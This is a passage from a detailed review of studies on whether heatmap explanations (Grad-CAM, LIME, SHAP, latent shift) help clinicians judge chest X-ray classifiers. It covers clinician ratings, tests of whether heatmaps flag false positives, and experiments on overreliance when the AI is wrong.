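Clinicians are the best judges of whether an explanation is readable and whether they would want it at work. But they can't tell from the picture whether it is faithful to the classifier, and they may like an explanation that doesn't help them diagnose better. Their ratings can also conflict with measured overlap, as the two radiologists' ratings did in the Hyderabad audit.

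### Grad-CAM or LIME?

Ihongbe and colleagues surveyed 26 clinicians online in August and September 2023, eight of them radiologists. Eighteen had more than ten years of medical experience, but 16 had never used an AI imaging tool and only four knew of explanation methods for medical images. The survey showed them Grad-CAM and LIME explanations for four cases of pneumonia on chest X-rays and four of COVID-19 on CT scans. The researchers had dropped SHAP before the survey, so the clinicians did not rate it.

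The 26 clinicians scored each method from 1 to 5 for usefulness and comprehensibility. For usefulness, 20 gave Grad-CAM at least 3 and six gave it less. LIME did worse, with nine clinicians giving it less than 2. For comprehensibility, 22 gave Grad-CAM at least 3, which the paper counts as a positive rating. But only nine gave it a 4 or 5, so about half the group chose 3, the middle of the scale. Six gave LIME a 4 or 5. The paper also reports five comprehensibility scores below 3 for Grad-CAM, which makes 27 ratings from 26 people, so at least one of these counts is slightly off.

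When required to choose one, 19 clinicians preferred Grad-CAM and six preferred LIME. If they had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1.5% of the time. This is reasonable evidence that clinicians like these prefer a colour overlay to a film that is mostly greyed out. It doesn't show that they found the overlay good, because they could have preferred it while thinking both explanations were mediocre.

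Eleven clinicians said the explanations had improved their trust in AI diagnosis, 12 were unsure and three reported no change. Nine were confident that the pictures were accurate and seven were not. According to the abstract, Grad-CAM did better than LIME on trust, but the paper reports these answers for both methods together, so they can't show which one clinicians trusted more.

Ihongbe and colleagues define the trust criterion as how truthfully an explanation reflects the model's decision process, which is faithfulness. But the clinicians had no way to test the network, so they could judge only plausibility when they answered the trust questions.

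Their written comments are more informative than the scores. Several worried that the picture might bias their reading, and one complained of "loss of focus on original image". Thirteen of the 26 said that Grad-CAM's colours made the scans harder to read, and only three disagreed. The main concern was for readers with colour blindness. With LIME, clinicians feared that the grey areas might hide something important and noted that some highlighted areas were irrelevant. Some asked for a confidence level beside the highlighted regions, and 15 wanted a written explanation as well. A developer can act on most of these comments without knowing whether the heatmap is faithful, for example by changing the colours or letting the reader switch the overlay off.

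The paper describes showing clinicians examples with and without pneumonia, but does not report showing them any wrong predictions, such as a normal film flagged as pneumonia. The pneumonia classifier had an accuracy of 91.03%, a sensitivity of 98.97% and a positive predictive value of 88.13%. These figures fit the usual Guangzhou test set of 624 films exactly if the classifier caught 386 of the 390 pneumonias and flagged 52 of the 234 normal films, which would make 52 of its 56 errors false positives. A clinician who found Grad-CAM useful for confirming a suspicion of pneumonia may have found it less useful after seeing an equally vivid patch on one of those 52 normal films.

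### A box and a written report

Grad-CAM's win over LIME is little evidence of how it would compare with other ways of presenting a result. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) tested eight formats and a condition with no explanation. The paper describes its 33 participants as physicians, although 15% were medical students. Only 12% worked in radiology, and most participants had little or no experience with AI diagnosis.

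The participants rated each format from 1 to 5 on how understandable and complete it was, whether it sped up diagnosis and whether they could use it in practice. The table gives the average scores for six of the nine formats.

| | Understandable | Complete | Fast | Usable in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3.24 | 1.85 | 2.64 | 2.64 |
| Heatmap | 2.73 | 2.03 | 2.06 | 2.42 |
| Bounding box | 3.67 | 2.91 | 3.36 | 3.55 |
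| Written report | 3.70 | 3.24 | 3.06 | 3.36 |
| Chatbot | 3.67 | 2.76 | 2.73 | 2.76 |
| Box and report | 4.18 | 3.91 | 3.82 | 3.88 |

The heatmap scored below no explanation on everything except completeness, and the difference in speed was statistically significant. Without the no-explanation option for comparison, the heatmap's 2.73 for understandability would look middling. Ihongbe and colleagues did not include that option, so their clinicians might also have preferred the plain film to either method, as some of the clinicians' comments suggest.

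Participants rated the combination of a box and a report highest on all four questions, which makes sense because it resembles what a radiologist would produce. A box marks one place without covering it in colour, and a report names the finding in familiar words. But neither necessarily explains how the classifier reached its score, because the box can be a second prediction about where the disease is, and the report can be text that another network generated from the same film.

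The material may also have favoured some formats. Wagner and Schlippe assembled at least some of the combinations themselves by adding reports to images from a public collection, and they note that no published system had yet combined a box with a chatbot. Participants were therefore rating formats rather than the output of a working system, which might draw the box in the wrong place or write a vague report. The printed examples of the heatmap and the box show different diseases. If each format came with its own X-rays, an easy X-ray could have raised the score of its format.

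About 88% of the participants agreed that an AI system should explain its diagnosis, perhaps because they wanted accountability or something to check the diagnosis against. But the same people rated heatmaps lower than no explanation on three of the four questions, so their agreement isn't a reason for developers to add heatmaps.

### Where the 50% comes from

Wagner and Schlippe also report that half of their participants trusted false AI diagnoses. This figure is the most likely to be repeated, and it needs careful interpretation.

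For each format, participants saw one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis and gave their own judgement. According to the abstract, 50% of the participants trusted false diagnoses across all the methods. The results section has only the phrase "50% trust false AI diagnoses", which could refer to a share of people or of answers. Half of 33 participants is not a whole number, so the figure is either rounded or a share of the answers. If it is a share of the answers, nearly every participant could have been fooled about half of the time, or about half of them could have been fooled every time.

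The text also doesn't report how often participants would have made the same mistakes without the AI diagnosis. Most were not radiologists, and some would have misread the films unaided, so a participant who agreed with a false diagnosis may have trusted the AI or may have reached the same conclusion independently. The 50% therefore doesn't measure the harm done by explanations, or even by AI advice. It also isn't an estimate for a hospital, because half of the AI diagnoses in the study were wrong and each format had only one wrong case.

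The comparison of formats has the same problem. Heatmaps led to the most false diagnoses, while the box and report led to 32% false and 20% partly false diagnoses, but each format had only one wrong case, so the difference could come from the film. The format could matter too, since a report can expose an error in a way that colours cannot. In one printed example, the AI diagnosis is atelectasis, but the report describes a small pneumothorax and otherwise clear lungs, a contradiction that a careful reader would notice. Participants gave many wrong answers even with their favourite format, so a high rating is a poor predictor of accuracy.

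### The most trusted picture

A study with three radiologists shows that trust in an explanation can differ from its measured effect on the classifier. In *Ensemble Image Explainable AI (XAI) Algorithm for Severe Community-Acquired Pneumonia and COVID-19*, Zou, Goh and colleagues (2023) combined SHAP with Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, and compared the result with LIME, SHAP, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and a plain saliency map. The radiologists trusted the combined heatmap most, with an average vote of 70.2%.

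However, the combined method did about as well as the others in a test of how much the prediction depended on the highlighted areas, so the radiologists' preference for it doesn't seem to reflect greater faithfulness. They may have liked the combined picture because it looked more like what they would have marked. Even so, its average IoU with the reference areas was 0.36, and only about half of the highlighted area was inside them.

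The vote is harder to interpret because the network predicted the risk of death in patients with pneumonia or COVID-19, rather than detecting pneumonia. A radiologist can judge whether a heatmap covers diseased lung, but a prediction of death might reasonably also depend on an enlarged heart or signs of frailty. Radiologists could vote against a heatmap that accurately showed these because it highlighted areas outside the pneumonia. With only three voters, one radiologist's preferences also have a large effect on the average.

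Some researchers try to avoid this ambiguity by explaining predictions with clinical concepts that doctors already use, such as consolidation or effusion, instead of coloured pixels. In one common design, the model first scores each concept and then calculates the diagnosis from those scores, so a doctor can inspect the second step. A neural network still does the first step, though, and it could score "consolidation" highly because of a hospital's marker.

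Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, found six studies in which clinicians evaluated concept-based explanations, with promising results. The closest to a direct comparison is a pair of prostate MRI studies. In one, ten radiologists rated attribution methods poorly, mainly because the methods located lesions inaccurately. In the other, seven radiologists rated an interactive concept-based system well. The studies had different designs and very small samples, so the use of concepts may not explain the difference in ratings. The radiologists' complaint also matters for pneumonia heatmaps, which often locate findings inaccurately.

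### Small studies with favourable results

Ud Din and colleagues' review covers 51 medical imaging studies in which people rated or used AI explanations. X-rays were the most common type of image, and Grad-CAM was the most common method, appearing in 20 studies. SHAP appeared in nine and LIME in six. The median study had 10 clinicians, so the studies by Ihongbe and colleagues, with 26 clinicians, and Wagner and Schlippe, with 33, are large for this field.

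The reviewers judged only eight of the 51 studies (15.7%) to be at low risk of bias. They started with a standard checklist of five questions about a study's methods and then adjusted for size. Any study with fewer than 10 clinicians counted as high risk regardless of its design, and one with 10 to 19 could be rated moderate risk at best. The reviewers admit that these thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, and their counts add up to 52 instead of 51. One of the eight low-risk studies had 118 participants who were not medical experts, which leaves seven low-risk studies of clinicians across all of medical imaging.

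The size adjustment also ignores the number of films clinicians were shown. Suppose a heatmap method goes badly wrong on one film in five. Four randomly chosen films would include no bad heatmaps about 41% of the time, and a researcher could guarantee that result by picking four clear examples. Asking 100 clinicians instead of 26 would measure opinion of those four films more precisely, but it wouldn't reveal the method's failures on other films. Ud Din and colleagues describe a survey of 97 clinicians that found high ratings for Grad-CAM's comprehensibility and trustworthiness. With a sample that large, a few enthusiasts are unlikely to have produced the result, but the survey can't show how the heatmaps affected diagnoses.

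The reviewers also counted how often explanations had a positive effect, using only studies that measured the outcome directly.

| Outcome | Studies measuring it | Positive result |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 76% |
| Trust | 33 | 73% |
| Diagnosis or decision | 34 | 68% |
| Usefulness in practice | 22 | 91% |
| Safety when the AI is wrong | 6 | 33% |

Explanations score best on usefulness (91%), which researchers usually measure by asking clinicians, and worst on safety (33%), which requires showing clinicians a wrong prediction and recording what happens. Only six studies did this, so the 33% represents two studies. Ud Din and colleagues treat the 91% as strong agreement that explanations are useful, but it may instead reflect questions that are easy to agree with. A doctor asked whether more information might help will rarely say no, especially if she has volunteered for a study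 of AI explanations and has seen only cases where the explanations look sensible.

Even the 68% for decisions is weaker evidence than it appears, because a gain can come from the AI prediction rather than the explanation. One of the review's positive examples is a study of 35 neurosurgeons who graded brain tumours on MRI. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI prediction alone, and to 88.5% with a prediction and a heatmap. The 0.8 percentage points added by the heatmap were not statistically significant. If the study had not tested the prediction alone, the whole six-point gain would have seemed to come from the heatmap.

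*Evaluation of Explainable AI by Medical Experts*, by Babakov, Rezgova and colleagues, found recurring problems in 42 studies published from 2018 to 2023. Many assessed an explanation without comparing it to an alternative, and few tested whether their results were statistically significant. Questions were often imprecise, so several in one survey could measure much the same thing.

Babakov and colleagues also distinguish between real tasks, in which a clinician uses the explanation to help make a decision about a patient, and proxy tasks, in which the clinician judges the explanation itself. Ihongbe and colleagues' survey and the vote among three radiologists are both proxy tasks. Proxy tasks are inexpensive to run and useful early in development, when they can reveal problems such as a picture that colour-blind readers can't use. They become a problem when a developer offers the ratings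 as evidence that a finished product improves care.

Clinicians can be wrong about whether they understand an explanation. In one of the low-risk studies in Ud Din and colleagues' review, 27 ophthalmologists rated how well they understood six kinds of output, then showed how well they actually did. They often overestimated their understanding. Clinicians could easily make the same mistake with Grad-CAM, because its rescaled colours can make weak evidence look strong.

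One remedy is to collect clinicians' ratings and also test the explanations against the network. Karagoz (2025), in *XIMED*, proposes doing both for LIME and SHAP explanations of chest X-rays, with separate model-centred and human-centred evaluations. This would at least show when clinicians favour an explanation that does badly on tests of the model. Evaluation on a real task would still be needed to show whether either result matters for patients.

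### When more trust makes things worse

Most of these studies treat higher trust as a benefit. Ud Din and colleagues do too, counting a study's result for trust as positive when an explanation increased it. Whether more trust is good depends on how often the AI is right.

In the earlier example, about 30 of every 100 flags from the classifier were right at a prevalence of 5%, and about 77 at 30%. The table shows how many decisions doctors would get right on 100 of these flags if they accepted 60% without a heatmap and 80% with one, whether or not the flag was right. A decision is right if the doctor accepts a true flag or rejects a false one.

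| | 30 flags right | 77 flags right |
|---|---|---|
| Without a heatmap | 46 | 55 |
| With a heatmap | 38 | 66 |

The heatmap increases trust by the same amount in a setting where most flags are right and in one where most are wrong, so a trust survey would give the same favourable result for both. But the heatmap improves decisions in the first setting and makes them worse in the second.

Lower trust can be the better outcome. In the prostate study, radiologists trusted the AI less after seeing heatmaps that located lesions poorly. They had noticed a real fault and responded sensibly, though the review counts the drop in trust as a negative effect.

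Ideally, a heatmap would make doctors more willing to accept true flags and less willing to accept false ones. If half of the flags were true and the two changes were equal, average trust would stay the same. A survey that measured only whether trust had increased would therefore show no benefit from such a heatmap.

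## Can a heatmap reveal that a positive finding is false?

Many developers expect a heatmap to lower doctors' trust in a classifier when it is wrong. If the classifier reports pneumonia because of something irrelevant, the heatmap should highlight an odd place, and the doctor should notice and dismiss the finding. *An Accurate and Explainable Deep Learning System Improves Interobserver Agreement* (2022), which describes a system for reading chest X-rays, lists this as one benefit of explainable systems, which are supposed to help experts identify individual cases where the model may be wrong.

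That can work only if false flags come with misplaced heatmaps more often than true flags do, which researchers can test without any doctors.

### A test at three sites

Chapagai and colleagues tested the claim in a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed. They trained a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, on NIH radiographs, then applied both to 21,834 other NIH films, 720 from Stanford and 3,000 from the two hospitals in Hanoi. The study covers twelve findings, including pneumonia, but the Stanford labels cover only eight. Each pairing of a film with a finding counts as one decision, for a total of 303,768 per network.

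Between 47% and 66% of the flags were false, depending on the network and the site, so there were many errors for a heatmap to reveal. Few of the flags were for pneumonia. At the NIH, pneumonia made up about 2% of the DenseNet-121 flags in the heatmap analysis (396 of 19,537). Adding consolidation and infiltration, the two kinds of pale area that pneumonia can cause, brings the share to about a third. The results therefore apply better to false positives on chest X-rays in general than to false pneumonia flags.

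The researchers judged how well placed a heatmap is by its anatomical enrichment, which is the share of the attribution on the chest divided by the share of the image that the chest covers. If the chest covers 40% of the image and receives 60% of the attribution, the enrichment is 0.60/0.40 = 1.5. A heatmap entirely on that chest would have an enrichment of 2.5. The researchers divide by the chest's share of the image because hospitals crop their films differently. On a tightly cropped film, the chest might fill 60% of the image, so even a meaningless heatmap would put 60% of its attribution there.

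Software drew the chest region around the lungs and heart and widened it slightly. Depending on the site, an average of 96% to 99% of the area that radiologists had marked as diseased lay inside this region. A heatmap with low enrichment therefore highlights places where these findings rarely occur.

To test whether enrichment separates true flags from false ones, the researchers calculated an area under the curve for error detection, which is the probability that a randomly chosen true flag has a higher enrichment than a randomly chosen false one. Suppose three true flags have enrichments of 1.4, 1.6 and 1.8, and two false flags have 1.5 and 1.7. The true flag is higher in three of the six pairs, so the area under the curve is 0.5, no better than chance.

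The rival signal was the classifier's own confidence, which needs no heatmap. The researchers measured it by the margin between the score p and the threshold t:

m = log(p/(1 − p)) − log(t/(1 − t))

With a threshold of 0.3, a score of 0.35 gives a margin of 0.23 and a score of 0.9 gives 3.04. Both films are flagged, but the first film's score is only just above the threshold.

| Area under the curve for detecting false flags | Confidence | Grad-CAM enrichment |
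|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, NIH | 0.646 | 0.484 |
| DenseNet-121, Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 |
| DenseNet-121, Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 |
| Transformer, NIH | 0.660 | 0.524 |
| Transformer, Stanford | 0.656 | 0.536 |
| Transformer, Hanoi | 0.681 | 0.522 |

Confidence beat enrichment in every row, but it is also a weak signal. At 0.646, a true flag has a larger margin than a false one in about 65 of 100 pairs. Enrichment was close to useless everywhere except for DenseNet-121 in Hanoi.

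LIME and SHAP gave much the same result on smaller samples of films, so the failure is not specific to Grad-CAM. For DenseNet-121, LIME's enrichment scored 0.496 at the NIH and 0.600 in Hanoi, and SHAP's scored 0.454 and 0.556. At Stanford, LIME scored 0.411, meaning its heatmaps were more concentrated on the chest when the flag was false. For the transformer, both methods stayed between 0.470 and 0.544.

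Labeling errors could also have hidden a real difference at the NIH, where software extracted the labels from radiology reports. Some of the "false" flags there are probably real findings that the reports or the software missed, and their heatmaps would look like those of true flags. But the same errors also count against the confidence score, which still reached 0.646. At Stanford, where panels of three or five radiologists set the labels, DenseNet-121's enrichment did no better than at the NIH.

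### A warning sign that changed direction

A weak signal can still be useful if it adds something to a stronger one. Chapagai and colleagues therefore fitted a formula that estimates the probability that a flag is true:

P(true) = σ(γ₀ + γ₁m + γ₂g + γ₃E)

Here σ turns any number into a probability, and g is the difference between the classifier's scores for the film and its mirror image. The researchers fitted the formula with and without the enrichment term E on half of the NIH test patients, then tested both versions on the remaining patients and at the other sites.

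Adding enrichment changed DenseNet-121's area under the curve by +0.002 at the NIH, −0.009 at Stanford and −0.023 in Hanoi. For the transformer, no change exceeded 0.005. The confidence intervals exclude a gain of more than 0.011 for either network at any site, so the study was large enough to detect a useful benefit.

The loss in Hanoi occurred because the relationship between heatmap concentration and true findings reversed. At the NIH, among flags with the same margin and the same g, those with more concentrated heatmaps were slightly more often false. The fitted formula therefore lowered the odds that a flag was true by about 7% for each standard deviation increase in enrichment. When the researchers refitted the formula on the Hanoi films, the same increase raised the odds by about 42%. A hospital in Hanoi using the NIH version would therefore have given lower odds to flags that were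 more likely to be true. Refitting on local films removed the harm but gave no clear benefit, with a change of +0.009 and a confidence interval from −0.008 to 0.024.

Much of the reversal probably came from the mix of findings. Heatmaps for an enlarged heart naturally concentrate on the chest, with a median enrichment of 1.94 in Hanoi, while those for infiltration are more spread out, with a median of 1.33. The findings also differ in how often their flags are correct. DenseNet-121 flagged infiltration on 195 Hanoi films, but only 58 films there showed it, so at least 70% of those flags were false.

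An invented example shows how this can produce a signal from nothing. Suppose that every heart flag has an enrichment of 1.9 and every infiltration flag has 1.3:

| | Heart flags | Infiltration flags |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment of every flag | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| True flags | 80 | 30 |
| False flags | 20 | 70 |

The area under the curve is 0.75 for all 200 flags together, counting ties as half, but exactly 0.5 within each finding, because true and false flags for the same finding have identical enrichments. The heatmap only shows which finding the classifier flagged, which the doctor can already read on the screen.

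The real data show the same pattern in a milder form. The median area under the curve for single findings was 0.51 at the NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi, much closer together than the pooled values of 0.484 and 0.618. Among all combinations of finding and site with at least 20 true and 20 false flags, DenseNet-121's enrichment beat chance in 3 of 20, and the transformer's in none of 23. Confidence beat chance in 14 of the 20 and 18 of the 23.

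A classifier can make a very different mix of errors at a new hospital, even if it still ranks films well. With the NIH thresholds, DenseNet-121's sensitivity for oedema fell from 42.4% at the NIH to 0.8% at Stanford. In Hanoi it flagged pneumonia on only 26 films, so it missed at least 220 of the 246 that showed it. A rule that depends on the mix of findings and errors would need labelled films from each new hospital, and the hospital could use those same films to reset the thresholds.

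### Setting aside the doubtful flags

A hospital could use a warning signal to decide which flags to show. The table shows the result of keeping half of DenseNet-121's 1,160 flags in Hanoi. The counts for each half are calculated from the shares of false flags that Chapagai and colleagues report.

| Flags kept | False | True | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,160 | 656 | 504 | 56.6% |
| The more confident half | about 244 | about 336 | 42.1% |
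| The half with the highest enrichment | about 292 | about 288 | 50.3% |

Selecting by confidence removes about 48 more false flags than selecting by enrichment and keeps about 48 more true ones. At the NIH, selecting by enrichment raised the share of flags that were false from 63.6% to 64.8%.

But even the better rule discards about 168 of the 504 true flags, which could withhold a correct warning about a patient who needs antibiotics. Sending flags with a small margin for a closer look is safer than deleting them. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that withholding some of a model's predictions from clinicians reduced the harm from automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice, but increased false negatives.

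More elaborate confidence measures haven't solved the problem. Bernhardt and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, compared nine confidence scores on six medical imaging datasets. None of the advanced methods consistently beat a simple baseline that takes confidence directly from the classifier's output. Jaeger, Lüth and Klein (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, also found that a baseline of this kind did best overall in a large comparison covering several sources of error.

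One study has directly tried to use explanations for this purpose on chest X-rays. According to Chapagai and colleagues, Ademola and Bodhani combined explanation quality with the model's confidence to decide when to hand a case to a human, and reported marginal gains within a single dataset in a 2026 preprint. The reversal between the NIH and Hanoi is a reason to doubt that even a small gain would hold at another hospital.

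A model's confidence gives some indication of whether its answer is right, but not of whether it used the right part of the film. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) tested this by masking the relevant region and checking whether a correct answer changed. Among the models that used the image at all, average confidence was lower for correct answers that depended on the region than for those that did not. High confidence is therefore not proof that an answer rests on sound evidence, although these models answer questions in words and the result may not carry over to a pneumonia classifier.

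### Why a false positive can look normal

DenseNet-121's heatmaps were placed about as well for false flags as for true ones. Median enrichment was between 1.55 and 1.67 for both groups at all three sites, and fewer than 3% of flags fell below 1, the level of an evenly spread heatmap. Even if every flag below 1 were false, a doctor who rejected them all would have caught fewer than 7% of the false flags at any site.

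To give a high score for pneumonia, the network must strongly detect patterns that it associates with pneumonia. Those patterns were in the lungs in most of the films it learned them from, so it will usually find them in the lungs on new films too. In a patient with heart failure, fluid at the lung bases appears as a pale area that can show the same patterns. The network responds to that area with a higher score, which can produce a false positive, and Grad-CAM colours the same area.

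DenseNet-121's heatmap also only rearranges the evidence behind the score. If the network mistakes heart failure for pneumonia, the heatmap shows where the mistaken evidence lies but provides no independent check on it. Enrichment and confidence were still almost uncorrelated among flags, because enrichment measures where the evidence is and confidence measures how much there is. However, the location carried little information about whether the flag was true.

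When the classifier reported no finding, heatmaps differed between right and wrong decisions. DenseNet-121's class evidence was more concentrated on the chest for findings it missed than for findings that were truly absent. In a typical miss, there was some evidence in the right area but not enough to pass the threshold. The margin already reflects this because the score falls just below the threshold, and the margin detected missed findings better than enrichment did.

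This test is limited because enrichment measures only whether the colour is on the chest, while a radiologist looks for disease underneath it. A red patch over a clear upper lobe can have the same enrichment as one over a consolidation, although only the first would make a radiologist doubt the finding. Chapagai and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one summary measure of each heatmap and that others, such as disagreement between methods, might work better.

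Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026), in *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, used a stricter comparison. They took X-rays from the VinDr-CXR collection with boxes that at least two of three radiologists agreed on, and made 1,528 heatmaps with integrated gradients for three networks. Even when the prediction was correct, the overlap was modest, and on average at most 15.3% of any network's attribution fell inside the boxes.

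They then looked at false positives in which the network had named the wrong disease on a film that did contain an abnormality. The attribution inside the boxes was 9.8% higher than the value calculated for a heatmap unrelated to the boxes (p = 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁶). The p-value shows that the excess is unlikely to be chance, but it doesn't measure the size of the excess. Still, the heatmaps tended to highlight real disease that the network had misnamed. A radiologist checking such a heatmap for pneumonia would find an abnormality in the coloured area and would have to recognize that it was oedema or a tumour instead.

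This result is limited because the rule for choosing which prediction to explain excluded consolidation, one of the main signs of pneumonia, along with atelectasis and pneumothorax. DenseNet-121's heatmaps also narrowly failed the random-weights test because they still had a correlation of 0.512 with the originals after the model's weights were randomized. This part of the audit also does not cover false positives on healthy films, which have no disease to highlight. Zain and colleagues conclude that reviewers should not treat overlap between a heatmap and a radiologist's box as evidence that the diagnosis is correct.

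### Two radiologists and 240 flags

A radiologist might notice something that neither enrichment nor overlap captures. In *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift* (2021), Cohen, Brooks and colleagues asked two radiologists to judge flagged findings directly, using ordinary heatmaps and a new kind of counterfactual image.

Their method, latent shift, needs a second network called an autoencoder. Its encoder E compresses a film x into a shorter list of numbers, z = E(x), and its decoder D rebuilds the film from the list. In this study the list had 4,608 numbers, compared with 50,176 pixels in a film of 224 by 224. The software works out how the classifier's score f would change if each number in the list rose slightly, and then moves the whole list in that direction:

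z_λ = z + λ · ∂f(D(z))/∂z

The decoder turns the shifted list back into an image, x′_λ = D(z_λ). A positive λ strengthens the features that raise the score, and a negative λ weakens them. In a simplified example, one number in z controls haze in the right lung and another controls heart size. If the gradient of the pneumonia score is 0.5 for the haze and 0 for the heart, a λ of −2 lowers the haze number by 1 and doesn't change the heart number. The software plays a series of these images as a short video, in which the features that led to the flag gradually fade.

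Shifting the pixels directly would not work, because tiny changes scattered over the film can lower the score without any visible difference, as Zhang and colleagues showed with their deceptive films. The decoder avoids this because it has learned to produce only images that look like chest films, but it also loses detail. Compressing and rebuilding a film without any shift lowered the score by an average of 0.12 when the finding was present and 0.04 when it was absent, so the video explains the classifier's response to a slightly different film.

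The radiologists, with two and 12 years of experience, judged 240 positive findings flagged by a DenseNet-121 classifier on NIH chest X-rays, half of them false. There were 40 each for atelectasis, enlarged heart, effusion, lung opacity, mass and pneumothorax. Pneumonia was not included, and lung opacity is the closest substitute.

Each radiologist saw every film twice, once with three ordinary heatmaps (plain gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients) and once with the latent shift video and a heatmap of what it changed. Each time, they rated their confidence in the prediction from 1 to 5. Ideally, every true positive would get a 5 and every false positive a 1.

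With latent shift, average confidence in true positives was 0.15 points higher than with the ordinary heatmaps (standard deviation 0.95, p = 0.01). Average confidence in false positives was 0.04 points higher (standard deviation 1.06, p = 0.57). Cohen and colleagues had expected lower ratings for false positives and see a risk of overconfidence. However, they note that some of the NIH labels may have been wrong.

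These results don't show that latent shift helped the radiologists tell true flags from false ones, even though the first increase is statistically significant and the second isn't. That depends on the difference between the two increases, which is only 0.11 points. If the 240 ratings in each group are treated as independent, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 23% of the time. A method that made radiologists a little more confident in everything could have produced the same results.

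*The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023), a short report on the same experiment, breaks the results down by finding. Latent shift did best on masses, where confidence rose by 0.25 for true positives and fell by 0.15 for false positives. On atelectasis, it rose by 0.23 and fell by 0.03. These are the two best results out of six, each based on 40 ratings of true positives and 40 of false positives, so they may partly reflect chance. Since every finding had the same number of ratings, the overall averages imply that confidence in the other four, including lung opacity, rose by about 0.1 on average for both true and false positives.

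The experiment did not include a viewing without an explanation, so it can't show whether the ordinary heatmaps helped or hurt. The heatmaps were also weak baselines. One radiologist wrote that the pixels highlighted by integrated gradients "seem to be all over the place". The study did not test Grad-CAM, LIME or SHAP, so it provides no direct evidence on whether radiologists can use them to spot a false positive.

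The mass findings include a good example of an explanation exposing an error. The classifier sometimes mistook a port, a small device implanted under the skin for giving drugs, for a mass. In the video the port shrank as the score fell, so the radiologist could see that the classifier had responded to the port, and could easily recognize the error because a port looks nothing like a tumour. False pneumonia findings will often be harder to recognize, because the video would show a pale area fading whether the cause was pneumonia or heart failure.

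Both radiologists noticed problems with pneumothorax, and one was sure that the classifier sometimes flagged it just because the film showed a chest tube. Doctors insert these tubes to drain air from around the lung, so the classifier can use the tube as a shortcut. A radiologist who spots this learns that the flag is poor evidence, but not that it is false, because some patients with a tube still have air around the lung, while in others the tube has already drained it. She has to check the edge of the lung herself.

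## Do heatmaps protect clinicians when the AI is wrong?

Researchers call it overreliance when a clinician accepts wrong advice from an AI. To test whether heatmaps reduce overreliance, an experiment has to compare clinicians who see wrong advice with a heatmap to clinicians who see it without one. Suppose that doctors working alone diagnose pneumonia on 20 of 100 X-rays of healthy lungs. When a classifier falsely flags all 100, they diagnose it on 50, and when each false flag comes with a heatmap, they diagnose it on 45. The flags caused 30 extra errors and the heatmaps prevented five of them. A study that compared only doctors working alone with doctors who saw flags and heatmaps would find 25 extra errors, but it couldn't show whether the heatmaps had helped or hurt.

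### A pneumonia model that detected old age

Sarah Jabbour and her colleagues published an experiment with both comparisons in *JAMA* in December 2023. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants took part. They worked in 13 US states and answered an online survey about nine patients with acute respiratory failure. Each case included the patient's symptoms, physical examination, laboratory results and chest radiograph. The clinicians judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were causing each patient's respiratory failure.

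The clinicians judged the first two cases without AI, the next six with an AI prediction, and the last with advice from an imaginary colleague. The Hospitalist reports that the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see the predictions with heatmaps and 231 to see them without. Miliard explains in *JAMA research* that three of the six predictions came from a standard model and three from models the researchers had deliberately biased.

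One biased model gave a high pneumonia rating to patients aged 80 or older. The researchers trained a network to predict age and presented its output to the clinicians as a pneumonia prediction. Its heatmap clearly showed this shortcut, highlighting signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of disease in the lungs. In one example the university published, the patient did not have pneumonia and the colours lay outside the lungs, yet some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia.

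AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives the accuracy in each condition:

| | Accuracy | Change from baseline (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI (baseline) | 73.0% | |
| Standard model, prediction alone | 75.9% | +2.9 |
| Standard model with heatmap | 77.4% | +4.4 |
| Biased model, prediction alone | 61.7% | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heatmap | 63.9% | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered 2.2 of the 11.3 points that clinicians lost to the biased predictions, a difference that was not statistically significant. Each group made about 2,000 judgements on the biased cases (more than 220 clinicians each judged three diagnoses in three cases). If these judgements were independent, the data would be consistent with a true effect anywhere from a loss of about 0.8 points to a gain of about 5.2. The real range must be wider, because answers from the same clinician resemble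 each other. The heatmaps may therefore have recovered none of the loss or close to half of it, but almost certainly not all of it.

According to The Hospitalist, the loss of accuracy came mainly from lower specificity, which means more false positives, and the heatmaps did little to change this. The figure combines all three diagnoses, so it doesn't show how many of the false positives were for pneumonia.

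Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team had deliberately made the heatmaps obvious and had expected clinicians to notice them. Chapagai and colleagues found that the heatmaps of real false positives usually lie on the chest, in about the same place as those of true positives. Doctors would therefore get a much fainter warning in ordinary use than Jabbour's participants did, which makes her result more worrying.

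However, these clinicians were hospital ward doctors or other ward staff, not radiologists. Two thirds did not know that patient demographics could systematically bias an AI model, so they had little reason to look for such bias in a heatmap. Radiologists who had learned to treat colour outside the lungs as a warning might have done better.

Based on the table, biased predictions in roughly a third of cases would cancel the benefit of the AI when clinicians see heatmaps, compared with roughly a fifth when they don't. This difference depends on gains of 1.5 and 2.2 points, and at least the second could easily be chance, so heatmaps may be less useful than these estimates suggest.

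### False alarms and missed cancers

The survey's accuracy figures combined false positives with missed diagnoses. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) measured them separately in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*. Six radiologists at one institution read the same 90 chest radiographs in four sessions. Half of the radiographs showed lung cancer. For each one, the radiologist decided whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan, so a false positive was a recommendation to scan a patient who had no tumour.

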